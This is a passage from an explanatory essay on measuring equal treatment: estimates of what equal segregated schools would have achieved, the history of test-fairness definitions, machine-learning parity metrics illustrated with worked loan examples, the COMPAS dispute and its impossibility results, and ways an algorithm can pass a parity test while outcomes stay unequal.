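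The estimates for family circumstances vary even more. Equal incomes and homeownership would have closed 106 percent of the 1940 gap when calculated with the Black coefficients, but only 25 percent with the white ones. Nobody had recorded Black incomes by county, so Margo had to estimate them.

County averages are also an imprecise measure of the school conditions each pupil experienced. A twenty-year-old in the 1940 figures might have left school ten years earlier, when conditions were worse. Such errors usually make schools look less important than they were.

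The economist Peter Orazem avoided that problem in a 1987 study of Maryland, which Margo summarizes. Between 1924 and 1938, Maryland published the share of elementary pupils in each county, by race, who reached the national norm on a standardized reading test. Orazem estimated that equal schools would have closed 24 to 57 percent of the gap in scores, with an average of 37 percent across the versions of his estimate. But the study had no measures of family background, so some of the effect attributed to schools may have come from better-off parents.

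### Wages and incomes

Carruthers and Wanamaker (2017), in *Separate and Unequal in the Labor Market*, estimated that truly equal schools would have reduced wage inequality in the South in 1940 by 29 to 48 percent. An earlier version (Carruthers and Wanamaker 2016) gave a range of 40 to 51 percent and explained the calculation in detail.

The 2016 version covers 11,394 men aged 18 to 25 in ten states. The 1940 census asked where people had lived in 1935, so Carruthers and Wanamaker could match each man to the county where he probably went to school and to that county's records for schools of his race. They combined figures such as class size, term length and spending into one index of school quality. Black men in the sample typically earned 59 percent as much per week as white men. The sample leaves out most independent farmers and tenants because the census did not record their income.

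Black men earned about 83 percent as much as white men of the same age in similar counties who had spent as many years in equally good schools. That comparison overstates what separate but equal could have done, because it assumes every Black pupil attended a school as good as the average white school, which a poor county could not have paid for. Carruthers and Wanamaker therefore also calculated what would have happened if each county had used its existing resources to give both races schools of the county's average quality. The wage gap would have shrunk by 24 to 27 percent if pupils had stayed in school no longer than before.

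Better schools would also have kept pupils longer. Carruthers and Wanamaker used evidence from the Rosenwald schools to estimate that Black men would have gained 1.19 years of schooling and white men would have lost 0.43. With these changes included, the gap shrinks by 40 to 45 percent. School quality also affected how much each year of schooling added to earnings. In an appendix, Carruthers and Wanamaker (2016) estimated that a man with twelve years of schooling from a county near the bottom of the quality ranking earned the same as a man with eight years from a county somewhat below the middle.

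One objection is that counties hostile to Black residents may have both underfunded their schools and underpaid them as workers, so that low wages caused by employers would be wrongly attributed to bad schools. To check this, Carruthers and Wanamaker looked at Black men who had changed counties since 1935, whose employers were not in the place where they had gone to school. The weekly wage gap left after accounting for schooling was almost the same for these men as for the full sample. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the men had moved only 83 miles on average, often to counties with similar schools.

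Employers also kept Black men out of many better jobs. If more schooling would not have opened those jobs, the estimates overstate the effect of schooling. Black men with equal schooling would then have earned about 74 percent as much as white men, instead of 83 percent.

Ashenfelter, Collins and Yoon (2005), in *Evaluating the Role of Brown vs. Board of Education in School Equalization*, found much smaller effects in the 1970 incomes of Southern-born men. For men born in the 1920s, the racial gap in log income was 0.59. Giving Black pupils the same class sizes as white pupils in their state would have raised Black men's log income by 0.085, closing 14 percent of the gap. Making school terms equally long would have closed 9 percent. For men born in the 1930s, whose schools had been less unequal, equal class sizes would have closed 10 percent of the gap and equal term lengths 4 percent.

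Several differences could explain why these estimates are so much lower. Ashenfelter and colleagues used state averages, which hide conditions in the worst counties, and equalized only one feature of the schools at a time. They also measured income in middle age, after the men had spent decades in a labor market that discriminated against them.

In *School Quality and Black-White Relative Earnings*, Card and Krueger (1991) asked how much the actual improvement of Black schools contributed to later progress. They collected class sizes, teachers' pay and term lengths for 18 segregated states from 1915 to 1966, and linked them to what Southern-born men earned for each year of schooling. The average racial wage gap among men narrowed from 40 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 1980. Better Black schools explain a fifth of that change, or about three percentage points. In *School Resources and Student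 Outcomes*, they found that racial gaps in earnings and schooling in the Carolinas also tended to follow the gap in school resources from one generation to the next.

Ashenfelter and colleagues report that the economist James Heckman and colleagues objected to the 1991 method because it ignored which men chose to leave the South. If the most capable pupils of good schools were also the most likely to move, their earnings would be weaker evidence of the schools' effect. Better schools also change which pupils stay in school longer, a related problem that Card and Krueger discuss in *Labor Market Effects of School Quality*. Men with eight years of schooling in a well-funded state may differ in ability from men with eight years in a poor one, so comparing their wages does not isolate the effect of the school.

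### A comparison across county borders

In *School Equalization in the Shadow of Jim Crow*, Card, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared Black children who lived near each other but on opposite sides of a county line, to account for hidden differences between places. The comparison depends on an unusual feature of how Mississippi funded its schools.

In 1920 Mississippi set up an "equalization" fund for counties that could not cover their school costs. Majority-Black counties already received a state grant for every child, and their officials spent most of it on white schools. This gave them so much money for each white pupil that the formula counted them as too rich to need help. By the late 1930s, 19 counties with about half of the state's Black residents got nothing from the fund. Counties that did receive money had to meet minimum standards for Black schools, at least on paper, so the fund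 widened the differences among Black children. Even in those counties, it was not designed to produce racial parity. In the late 1930s the state's standard monthly salary was $60 for white teachers and $20 for Black teachers.

The average county spent about $5 a year on instruction per Black pupil. Across the state, each extra dollar was associated with about a tenth of a year more schooling among Black 14- to 18-year-olds. The estimated effects were larger, though less precise, near the borders between counties with and without equalization money. This makes it less likely that the statewide result came from some hidden advantage of the better-funded counties.

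Card and colleagues also traced about 5,800 Black children from the 1940 census to the 2000 census, when they were in their sixties and seventies. Each extra dollar of school spending in 1940 was associated with about 3 percent more income sixty years later. Extending these results to the white level of spending, about $25 per pupil, they estimate that Black children would have gained at least 50 percent more income and two years of schooling, enough to close about two-thirds of the schooling gap.

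No Mississippi county spent more than about $14 on a Black pupil, far short of $25. The forecast assumes that the twentieth extra dollar would have done as much as the first. Another estimate in the paper, which lets the effect change at $5, casts doubt on this. In that estimate, each extra dollar added a quarter of a year of schooling below $5 but less than 0.04 of a year above it. At the lower rate, an extra $20 in an average county would have added about three-quarters of a year. The evidence that the first few dollars mattered a great deal is much stronger than the evidence for the full two years in the forecast.

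Spending per white pupil ranged from $15 to $50 across Mississippi, but it had no measurable relation to how much schooling white pupils received. The state could probably have moved a good deal of money to Black schools without shortening white children's education.

### What desegregation changed

All these estimates concern schools that are improved but still separate. Ashenfelter and colleagues also studied what happened when the separation ended. In 1962 less than 1 percent of Black students in the South attended school with white students. Federal funding rules and court orders then desegregated schools rapidly. Nearly all Black Southerners born before about 1948 had gone to all-Black high schools, but the great majority of those born in 1953 had not.

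That speed allows a comparison between people close in age. Ashenfelter and colleagues compared the 1990 incomes of Southern-born Black men who had finished school just before the change with those of men a few years behind them. They used Northern-born Black men of the same ages to remove the ordinary effect of age on income. After that adjustment, the Southerners who finished after desegregation did better than those who finished before it, partly because they had stayed in school longer. Some Northern schools were also desegregating at the time, which could make the benefit look smaller than it was.

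The economist Jonathan Guryan found in 2004 that desegregation reduced Black high school dropout rates in the 1970s by two to three percentage points. Ashenfelter and colleagues note that students who had spent more years in desegregated schools did not gain more than those who had spent fewer. That is hard to reconcile with a benefit that built up through years of better teaching.

By the 1960s, Black and white schools in the South were already close on several measures. In 1940, Black teachers averaged 13.9 years of education and white teachers 15.1, but by 1960 the averages were 15.8 and 15.7. Later gains suggest that something beyond the features officials counted also mattered, though not necessarily separation itself. For example, a national survey published in 1966 found that teachers in Black secondary schools scored 10 to 15 percent below those in white schools on a short test of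 verbal skill. Desegregation changed children's teachers, buildings, courses and classmates together, and these studies measure the combined effect.

### The gap that equal schools would have left

By nearly all of these estimates, equal schools would have helped Black children substantially but would not have closed the gaps with white children. Much of the remaining gap traced back to slavery through parents' illiteracy, which alone accounted for more than half of the attendance gap in Margo's 1900 sample.

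Unequal schools also affected later generations. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that the difference in parents' education accounted for about a quarter of the 1970 income gap among men born in the 1920s and 1930s. Many of those parents had attended the schools that county boards stripped of funding after 1890. The equation counts their lack of education under F, the family, although school boards had helped cause it. The figures for schools can still be used to estimate what a state could have achieved for the children then in school, but they understate the harm done by decades of unequal schooling.

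An invented example shows how long such a gap could last. Suppose parents pass on half of any educational gap to their children, and a state makes its schools fully equal in 1900. The first generation of pupils still has half the original gap, their children have a quarter, and their grandchildren, at school around 1950, have an eighth. Equal schools would eventually have closed most of the gap, but only if states had kept them equal for half a century and nothing else had held Black families back.

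Closing the gap sooner would have required Margo's "separate-plus-redistribution", and the attendance figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra Black schools would have needed. With the Black coefficients, equal schools would have closed between 40 and 76 percent of the gap. If the effects were linear, closing all of it would have taken an improvement of 1.3 to 2.5 times the existing difference between the schools. White schools had 3.6 teachers per 100 pupils and Black schools had 2.7, so Black schools would have needed about 3.9 to 5, with similar advantages in their other characteristics. A state that did this would have failed the parity test, because |m(A) − m(B)| is the same size whichever group is ahead.

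## How equal treatment became a set of formulas, from 1968

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by employers and by institutions that received federal money, including universities. Many of them used tests to select applicants, and the tests soon came under scrutiny. In 1964 an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black job applicant, by using a five-minute screening test that made no allowance for unequal backgrounds. The state's supreme court then found that Myart had passed the test, so it did not rule on whether the test was fair.

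Psychologists tried to answer that question by defining a fair test mathematically. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) shows that machine-learning researchers arrived at many of the same definitions in the 2010s. Most are parity tests that differ in m, the quantity that has to match.

### What psychologists meant by a fair test

Robert Guion, who studied hiring, wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination exists when people "with equal probabilities of success on the job" have unequal probabilities of getting the job. But an employer cannot observe anyone's probability of success, so it has to rely on predictions.

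In *Test Bias* (1966), published as a journal article in 1968, Cleary proposed a way to check those predictions. Cleary worked for the Educational Testing Service, which ran the teacher examination in South Carolina. The method fits one line that predicts all students' college grades from their scores on the SAT, a college admission test. The test is biased against a group if its members consistently earn better grades than the line predicts, and biased in their favor if they consistently earn worse ones. Cleary studied three integrated colleges. At the two in the East, the separate lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the Southwest, Black students earned lower grades than their SAT scores predicted.

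Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet this standard and still shut out many people who would have succeeded. He proposed that an institution select from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report that became a journal article in 1973, Cole looked only at applicants who would succeed if selected, and argued that they should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Cole compared the rules on an invented pool of 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places. In this pool, 31 percent of minority applicants and 50 percent of majority applicants would succeed if selected.

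| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| In proportion to successes (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Highest predicted performance, with a bonus for minority applicants | 20% | 20% |

The same regression line predicts performance for both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's method. But the groups are one standard deviation apart on the test and only half a standard deviation apart in later performance. Selecting the people with the highest predicted performance therefore produces a much wider gap between the groups' selection rates than between their success rates.

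Cole argued that the usual rule favored the institution, which wanted as few failures as possible, over the applicants. It also penalized members of any group for whom the test predicted poorly, although the institution had chosen the test. The equal-chance rule made the institution responsible for finding a better predictor. In Cole's five examples, it lowered the success rate of those selected by at most seven percentage points.

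Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that such rules conflict. Let A be group membership, R the test score, Y later performance, and ρ the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. If the variables are normally distributed, Cleary's standard requires ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY and Thorndike's requires ρ_AR = ρ_AY. Darlington's third standard, which Cole's rule satisfies, requires ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY. A fourth standard requires no correlation between group and score.

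Suppose group membership correlates 0.2 with performance, and the test correlates 0.5 with performance. A fair test would then correlate 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or zero with group membership, depending on the standard. Under Cleary's standard, a test that predicts performance less well may correlate more strongly with race and still count as fair. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group membership.

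In 1973 Robert Linn described another definition, under which the people selected from each group succeed equally often. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) already set out four distinct models for readers without technical training. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring equal chances of selection across groups, both for people who would succeed and for people who would fail.

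Research on these definitions stopped almost completely after a journal devoted an issue to them in March 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this partly to the lack of an agreed way to choose among the definitions. Linn pointed out that each formula contained a value judgment that its users needed to state openly. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to drop group parity, decide what they valued, including the reduction of disadvantage, and maximize it. Testing researchers turned to the narrower problem of whether people of equal ability in different groups were equally likely to answer a particular question correctly. In 2001, Cole wrote that decades of work had produced no analysis that could "unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness".

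### The metrics, from one table of predictions

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into yes and no. Suppose a lender uses one to predict who will repay a loan, and approves everyone it marks yes. An approved applicant who repays is a true positive, and one who defaults is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and one who would have defaulted is a true negative.

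In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The base rate, the share who would repay, is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 100 | 160 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 400 | 640 |
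| Total approved | 500 | 320 |

In both groups, the lender approves 80 percent of applicants who would repay (the true positive rate) and 20 percent of those who would default (the false positive rate). The lender satisfies some of the main parity metrics and fails others.

| Metric | What must match | Group A | Group B | Earlier version in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 32% | Darlington's fourth standard, roughly |
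| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Cole |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | Petersen and Novick |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% | Linn |
| No common name | Approvals per person who would repay | 1.0 | 1.6 | Thorndike |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the names equalized odds and equal opportunity. The lender passes both tests and fails the other three. Which group it favors also depends on the metric's denominator, as with spending per pupil. Group B has fewer approvals per applicant, but more approvals per person who would repay.

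Demographic parity is the easiest to check, because the lender needs only its own decisions. The other metrics require knowing who would have repaid, which a lender seldom knows about the people it refused. But demographic parity can also penalize accuracy. A perfect classifier would fail it in the example, approving 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives this as the motivation for equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always satisfies. The lender could reach demographic parity by cutting group A's approvals to 320, which is a form of levelling down.

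Calibration applies when a program gives each person a score, such as a 70 percent chance of repaying, instead of a yes or no. The score is calibrated within groups if 70 percent of the people with that score in each group repay, and likewise for every other score. Some researchers use a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same score repay equally often in each group. Cleary's earlier standard is related to calibration, and both are properties of the score itself, while the other metrics also depend on the cutoff the lender chooses.

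A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 60 percent, and the approved applicants all score 90 percent in group A and 70 percent in group B, then 90 percent of those approved in group A will repay, compared with 70 percent in group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Many US courts and parole boards consult it. Northpointe bases the scores on 137 questions, none about race, so COMPAS is facially neutral in the same sense as South Carolina's pay schedule. A positive prediction is bad for the defendant, since it labels them high risk.

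In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants to have been labeled low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

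Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both races, a standard called predictive parity. ProPublica had compared error rates, the basis of equalized odds. Other critics of ProPublica, led by Anthony Flores, tested the scores and found them calibrated.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalyzed the records of 6,150 of the defendants and confirmed both sides' main findings. The scores were roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above. The error rates were unequal both at ProPublica's cutoff of 4 and at 7, which some critics preferred.

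Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentencing. Suppose a judge gives one sentence to everyone labeled high-risk and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the gap between two racial groups' average sentences equals the extra time the label adds multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If the label adds ten months and the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, the gap is two months.

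The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that extra false positives for Black defendants seem unfair to them if a high score leads to prison, but not if it leads to a useful service.

### Why no tool could have satisfied both sides

In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive predictions that are correct. The ratio of false positives to true positives is then

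(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

which rearranges to Chouldechova's result:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the lender improves its predictions for group B until 80 percent of the group's approved applicants repay, as in group A, and keeps the true positive rate at 80 percent. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 percent, against 20 percent in group A, so the predictions now satisfy predictive parity but no longer satisfy equalized odds.

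In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and TPR were equal, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also gave a high-risk label to a greater share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Base rates therefore account for much of the gap, but this does not show that the gap was acceptable or that the base rates were accurate.

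Chouldechova's conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if PPV is 100 percent, because neither group then has any false positives. A lender could reach that PPV without perfect prediction by identifying half of each group's future repayers with certainty and approving only them. This would satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds despite the different base rates. However, a third of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with a ninth in group B.

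Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

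A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

For group A this gives y = 1 − x, and for group B it gives y = (1 − x)/4. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

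Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold even approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Suppose the lender's future repayers have the same average score in both groups. That average would have to be at least 93 percent for the two groups' future defaulters to have average scores within five points of each other.

These results do not depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of human judges would face the same conflict. Darlington had found the same two exceptions for his correlations in 1971.

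### When the metrics can be reconciled

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examined a different pair of metrics. The three researchers, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, showed that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is random. The reason is that the share of a group that the lender approves is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If the error rates match, the gap between the groups is

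(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

In the worked example, the gap is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percentage points. If the lender wanted to cut it to five points while keeping equalized odds, its true positive rate could be at most about 17 points above its false positive rate, so it would approve future repayers only slightly more often than future defaulters.

In one example from Bargh and colleagues, a bank fully satisfies both metrics. It has 6,000 mortgage applicants with long careers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 younger applicants, a tenth of whom would. In each group, it preselects 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not. The bank could have got the same result by choosing applicants at random.

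Bargh and colleagues therefore advise regulators and auditors to compare base rates before insisting on demographic parity, or on relaxed versions of it such as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice. If the base rates are close, the choice between the two metrics makes little difference, but if they are far apart, someone has to decide how much of each to give up. Organizations often can't follow this advice, because they use demographic parity when they lack reliable data on outcomes, which they would also need to calculate the base rates.

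The philosopher Fabian Beigang has proposed comparing matched pairs, people from different groups who are alike in every other relevant respect. Matching should even out the groups' base rates, so predictive parity and equalized odds could both hold. But matching can remove the inequality an auditor set out to measure. If Black applicants have lower incomes because of past discrimination, comparing them only with white applicants on the same income leaves out the effect of that discrimination. Margo's adjustment for teachers' schooling had the same weakness.

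### Which metric matters

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how to treat the person, which also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In one of Hellman's examples, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies, but treats the baby anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill. She should find John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial, where a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

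The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman argues that a legal system owes everyone the same balance between these errors, and that a ten-to-one standard for white defendants and a lower one for Black defendants would be unequal treatment. She therefore recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. COMPAS made more false positives than false negatives for Black defendants and the reverse for white defendants, which suggests that it gave less weight to wrongful detention when the defendant was Black.

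Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead. A court could apply the same standard of evidence to both groups and still produce different error ratios if one group contains more people with strong evidence against them. So she treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it.

Hellman's measure is also ambiguous. She defines it with error rates, but Blackstone was comparing numbers of people. In the loan example, the false positive and false negative rates are equal in both groups, so the ratio is one to one. Counting people, group A has 100 false positives and 100 false negatives, while group B has 160 and 40. Anyone who uses the measure has to say which version they mean, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

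Hellman thinks an unequal ratio should prompt people to ask whether the data are accurate and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. Data can mislead because arrest records, for example, reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. To illustrate compounding, Hellman imagines Black defendants who left school early because their schools were inferior. If a tool treats little schooling as a sign of risk, the state that gave them worse schools can cite their lack of schooling as a reason to keep them in prison.

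Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate predictions can be objectionable but gives a different reason. In an unequal society, members of a disadvantaged group more often have characteristics associated with bad outcomes, even when those outcomes never happen to them. Even an accurate tool will therefore wrongly predict bad outcomes for that group more often. Eidelson's main objection is that giving opportunities mostly to groups that already have them harms society by encouraging stereotypes, concentrating poverty and weakening the networks through which people find work.

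This objection would still apply if the predictions were perfect and there were no errors to compare. Unlike Hellman's second inquiry, it does not require tracing the history behind each applicant's record. But it does not specify how large a gap is too large, or how much accuracy an institution should give up to narrow it. Hellman's account explains why a particular defendant might have a personal complaint against the state, which Eidelson's does not.

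Other philosophers favor calibration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden argues that it is the only common statistical metric that fairness requires, because a score should be equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. Hedden uses an example in which people are assigned to two rooms, and critics reply that real racial groups, unlike the groups in the rooms, have histories. Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for Black and white people can still mean different things for other groups those people belong to.

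The loan example shows why a lender would want calibration. A yes means an 80 percent chance of repayment in group A but a 50 percent chance in group B. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $2,000 on each default. It would gain $200,000 on its approvals in group A and lose $160,000 on those in group B. If it knew each applicant's group, it would have a reason to refuse everyone in group B, including the 200 who would repay. Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that scores without calibration give decision-makers an incentive to treat groups differently.

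But calibration alone is a weak safeguard, because a score can be calibrated without using the available information well. Suppose a lender gives everyone in group A a score of 50 percent and everyone in group B a score of 20 percent. If those are the groups' actual repayment rates, the scores are calibrated. With a cutoff of 40 percent, the lender would approve all of group A and none of group B, without considering anything about an applicant except their group.

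The most practical position is to separate the score from the decision. Analysts make the score as accurate and well calibrated as they can, and the institution then sets the cutoff according to how serious each kind of error is. Eidelson cites a 2018 paper in which Kleinberg and other colleagues argue that a decision-maker who cares about the mix of people selected should keep the best available predictions and change the cutoff for each group. Robert Long argues that separate cutoffs can be fair when errors harm one group more than another. A wrongful refusal might do more harm in group B, for example, if its members have few other places to borrow.

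The advantage of this approach over imposing a metric directly is that the lender can see how many extra defaults it is accepting and how many more good borrowers it is reaching. It works less well when the outcome data are faulty, because the scores and estimated costs will be wrong. It also leaves open who decides what a wrongful refusal costs, since a lender can count its own losses precisely but has little reason to count the applicant's.

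In 1971, Darlington had proposed a way to make that judgment explicit. An institution would choose a number, k, for how far a minority applicant's predicted performance could fall below another applicant's with the two still considered equally desirable. If k was zero, the institution would select on predicted performance alone. Any institution that uses a different cutoff for each group is choosing some value of k, even if it describes the policy as demographic parity or equal opportunity.

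## How an algorithm can satisfy a parity metric while outcomes stay unequal

If a lender's records pass a parity test, one quantity matches across the groups the lender chose to compare. This is weak evidence about people's outcomes if the lender recorded the wrong quantity, if an average hides how some people fared, or if the important effects come after the decision. An extra measurement can usually expose the problem, though some are expensive.

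### The label stands in for the wrong thing

A prediction program learns from a recorded outcome that may be only a rough substitute for what its users care about. American health systems use commercial programs to find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them. As a result, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The article cites an industry estimate that programs of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

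A program can pass a parity test that uses costs as the outcome and still treat equally sick patients differently. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,500 to a white patient's yearly bill and $2,000 to a Black patient's, and the program offers help to anyone whose predicted bill reaches $10,000. Even if it predicted every bill perfectly, and so satisfied equalized odds and predictive parity, white patients would qualify with four conditions and Black patients would need five.

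To find the problem, an auditor has to compare the health of patients who have the same score, which requires clinical records as well as bills. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Using it reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. The new label probably has a milder version of the same flaw, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people with less access to care will look healthier than they are.

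### Averages hide the people inside them

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications each from Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and accepts all the Black men and all the white women. It has accepted half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly for race and for sex. But it has rejected every Black woman and every white man.

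The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list that work among the main methods for intersecting groups. Kearns and colleagues proposed testing every subgroup in a large, predefined collection. For demographic parity, the requirement is

(subgroup's share of all applicants) × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ tolerance.

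Each subgroup in the example makes up a quarter of the applicants and differs from the overall rate by 50 percentage points, so the left side is 0.125. For a subgroup that made up 1 percent of applicants and had no acceptances, it would be only 0.005. Weighting by size keeps a few unusual cases from making an algorithm fail the test, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

Some weighting is hard to avoid, because rates for small groups are unreliable. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so an employer with 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten per combination. If the true acceptance rate is 50 percent, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for a group of ten, 5 for a group of 100 and 1.6 for a group of 1,000. An auditor who tested all 1,024 combinations at the usual 5 percent significance level would also expect about 51 false alarms.

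Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, encountered this problem in the COMPAS records from Florida, where the test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. With those groups included, one program's equalized-odds gap was 1.000, the largest possible value. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296.

Pooling data from different decisions can hide a gap as effectively as pooling data from different people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used models trained on each employer's existing staff to choose which applicants to recommend. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black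 applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. For 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data, the models recommended Black applicants at less than 0.8 times the rate of the most-recommended group, and the gap was statistically significant. About a quarter of Black candidates' applications went to those positions. This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Without a correction for testing so many positions at once, the share of positions would have been 17.6 percent.

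Checking each position requires knowing applicants' race, but about 60 percent of the applicants in Bommasani and colleagues' study had not reported theirs. The researchers included a position only if at least 30 applicants had, so they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for effects on Black applicants, and they expect that their results understate the problem. A vendor could ask more people for their race, but this would reduce applicants' privacy and might reduce their trust.

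Even testing every job separately cannot show whether the same people are rejected each time. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 percent from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if each model had decided independently. Finding this pattern requires tracking applicants across employers, which a shared vendor can do but a single employer cannot.

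### The rates match but the wrong people get in

In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues objected that demographic parity does not depend on who is selected within each group. In one example, talented students go into finance in one group and engineering in another. A recruiter who looks for economics students may hire at equal rates from both groups but miss the talented students in the second.

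Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 would do the job well, and the recruiter hires 20 from each. In group A, 16 of those hired do well, but in group B only 4 do. In the recruiter's records, hires from group B will fail four times as often, although the two groups had equally many capable applicants. Training a hiring program on those records could turn the recruiter's mistake into a lasting disadvantage for group B. Checking for equal opportunity would reveal the mistake, since the true positive rates are 80 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B, but calculating them requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

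Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Popoola and Sheppard write it as

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × D(x, x′),

where x and x′ are two people, D measures how different they are in relevant respects, d measures how differently the program f treats them, and L sets how quickly treatment may change as people become less alike. The difficulty is choosing D. If D counts the subject of a degree as relevant, it allows the recruiter to treat a talented engineer and a talented economist differently. Courts had a similar difficulty in deciding whose situations were alike under the equal protection clause.

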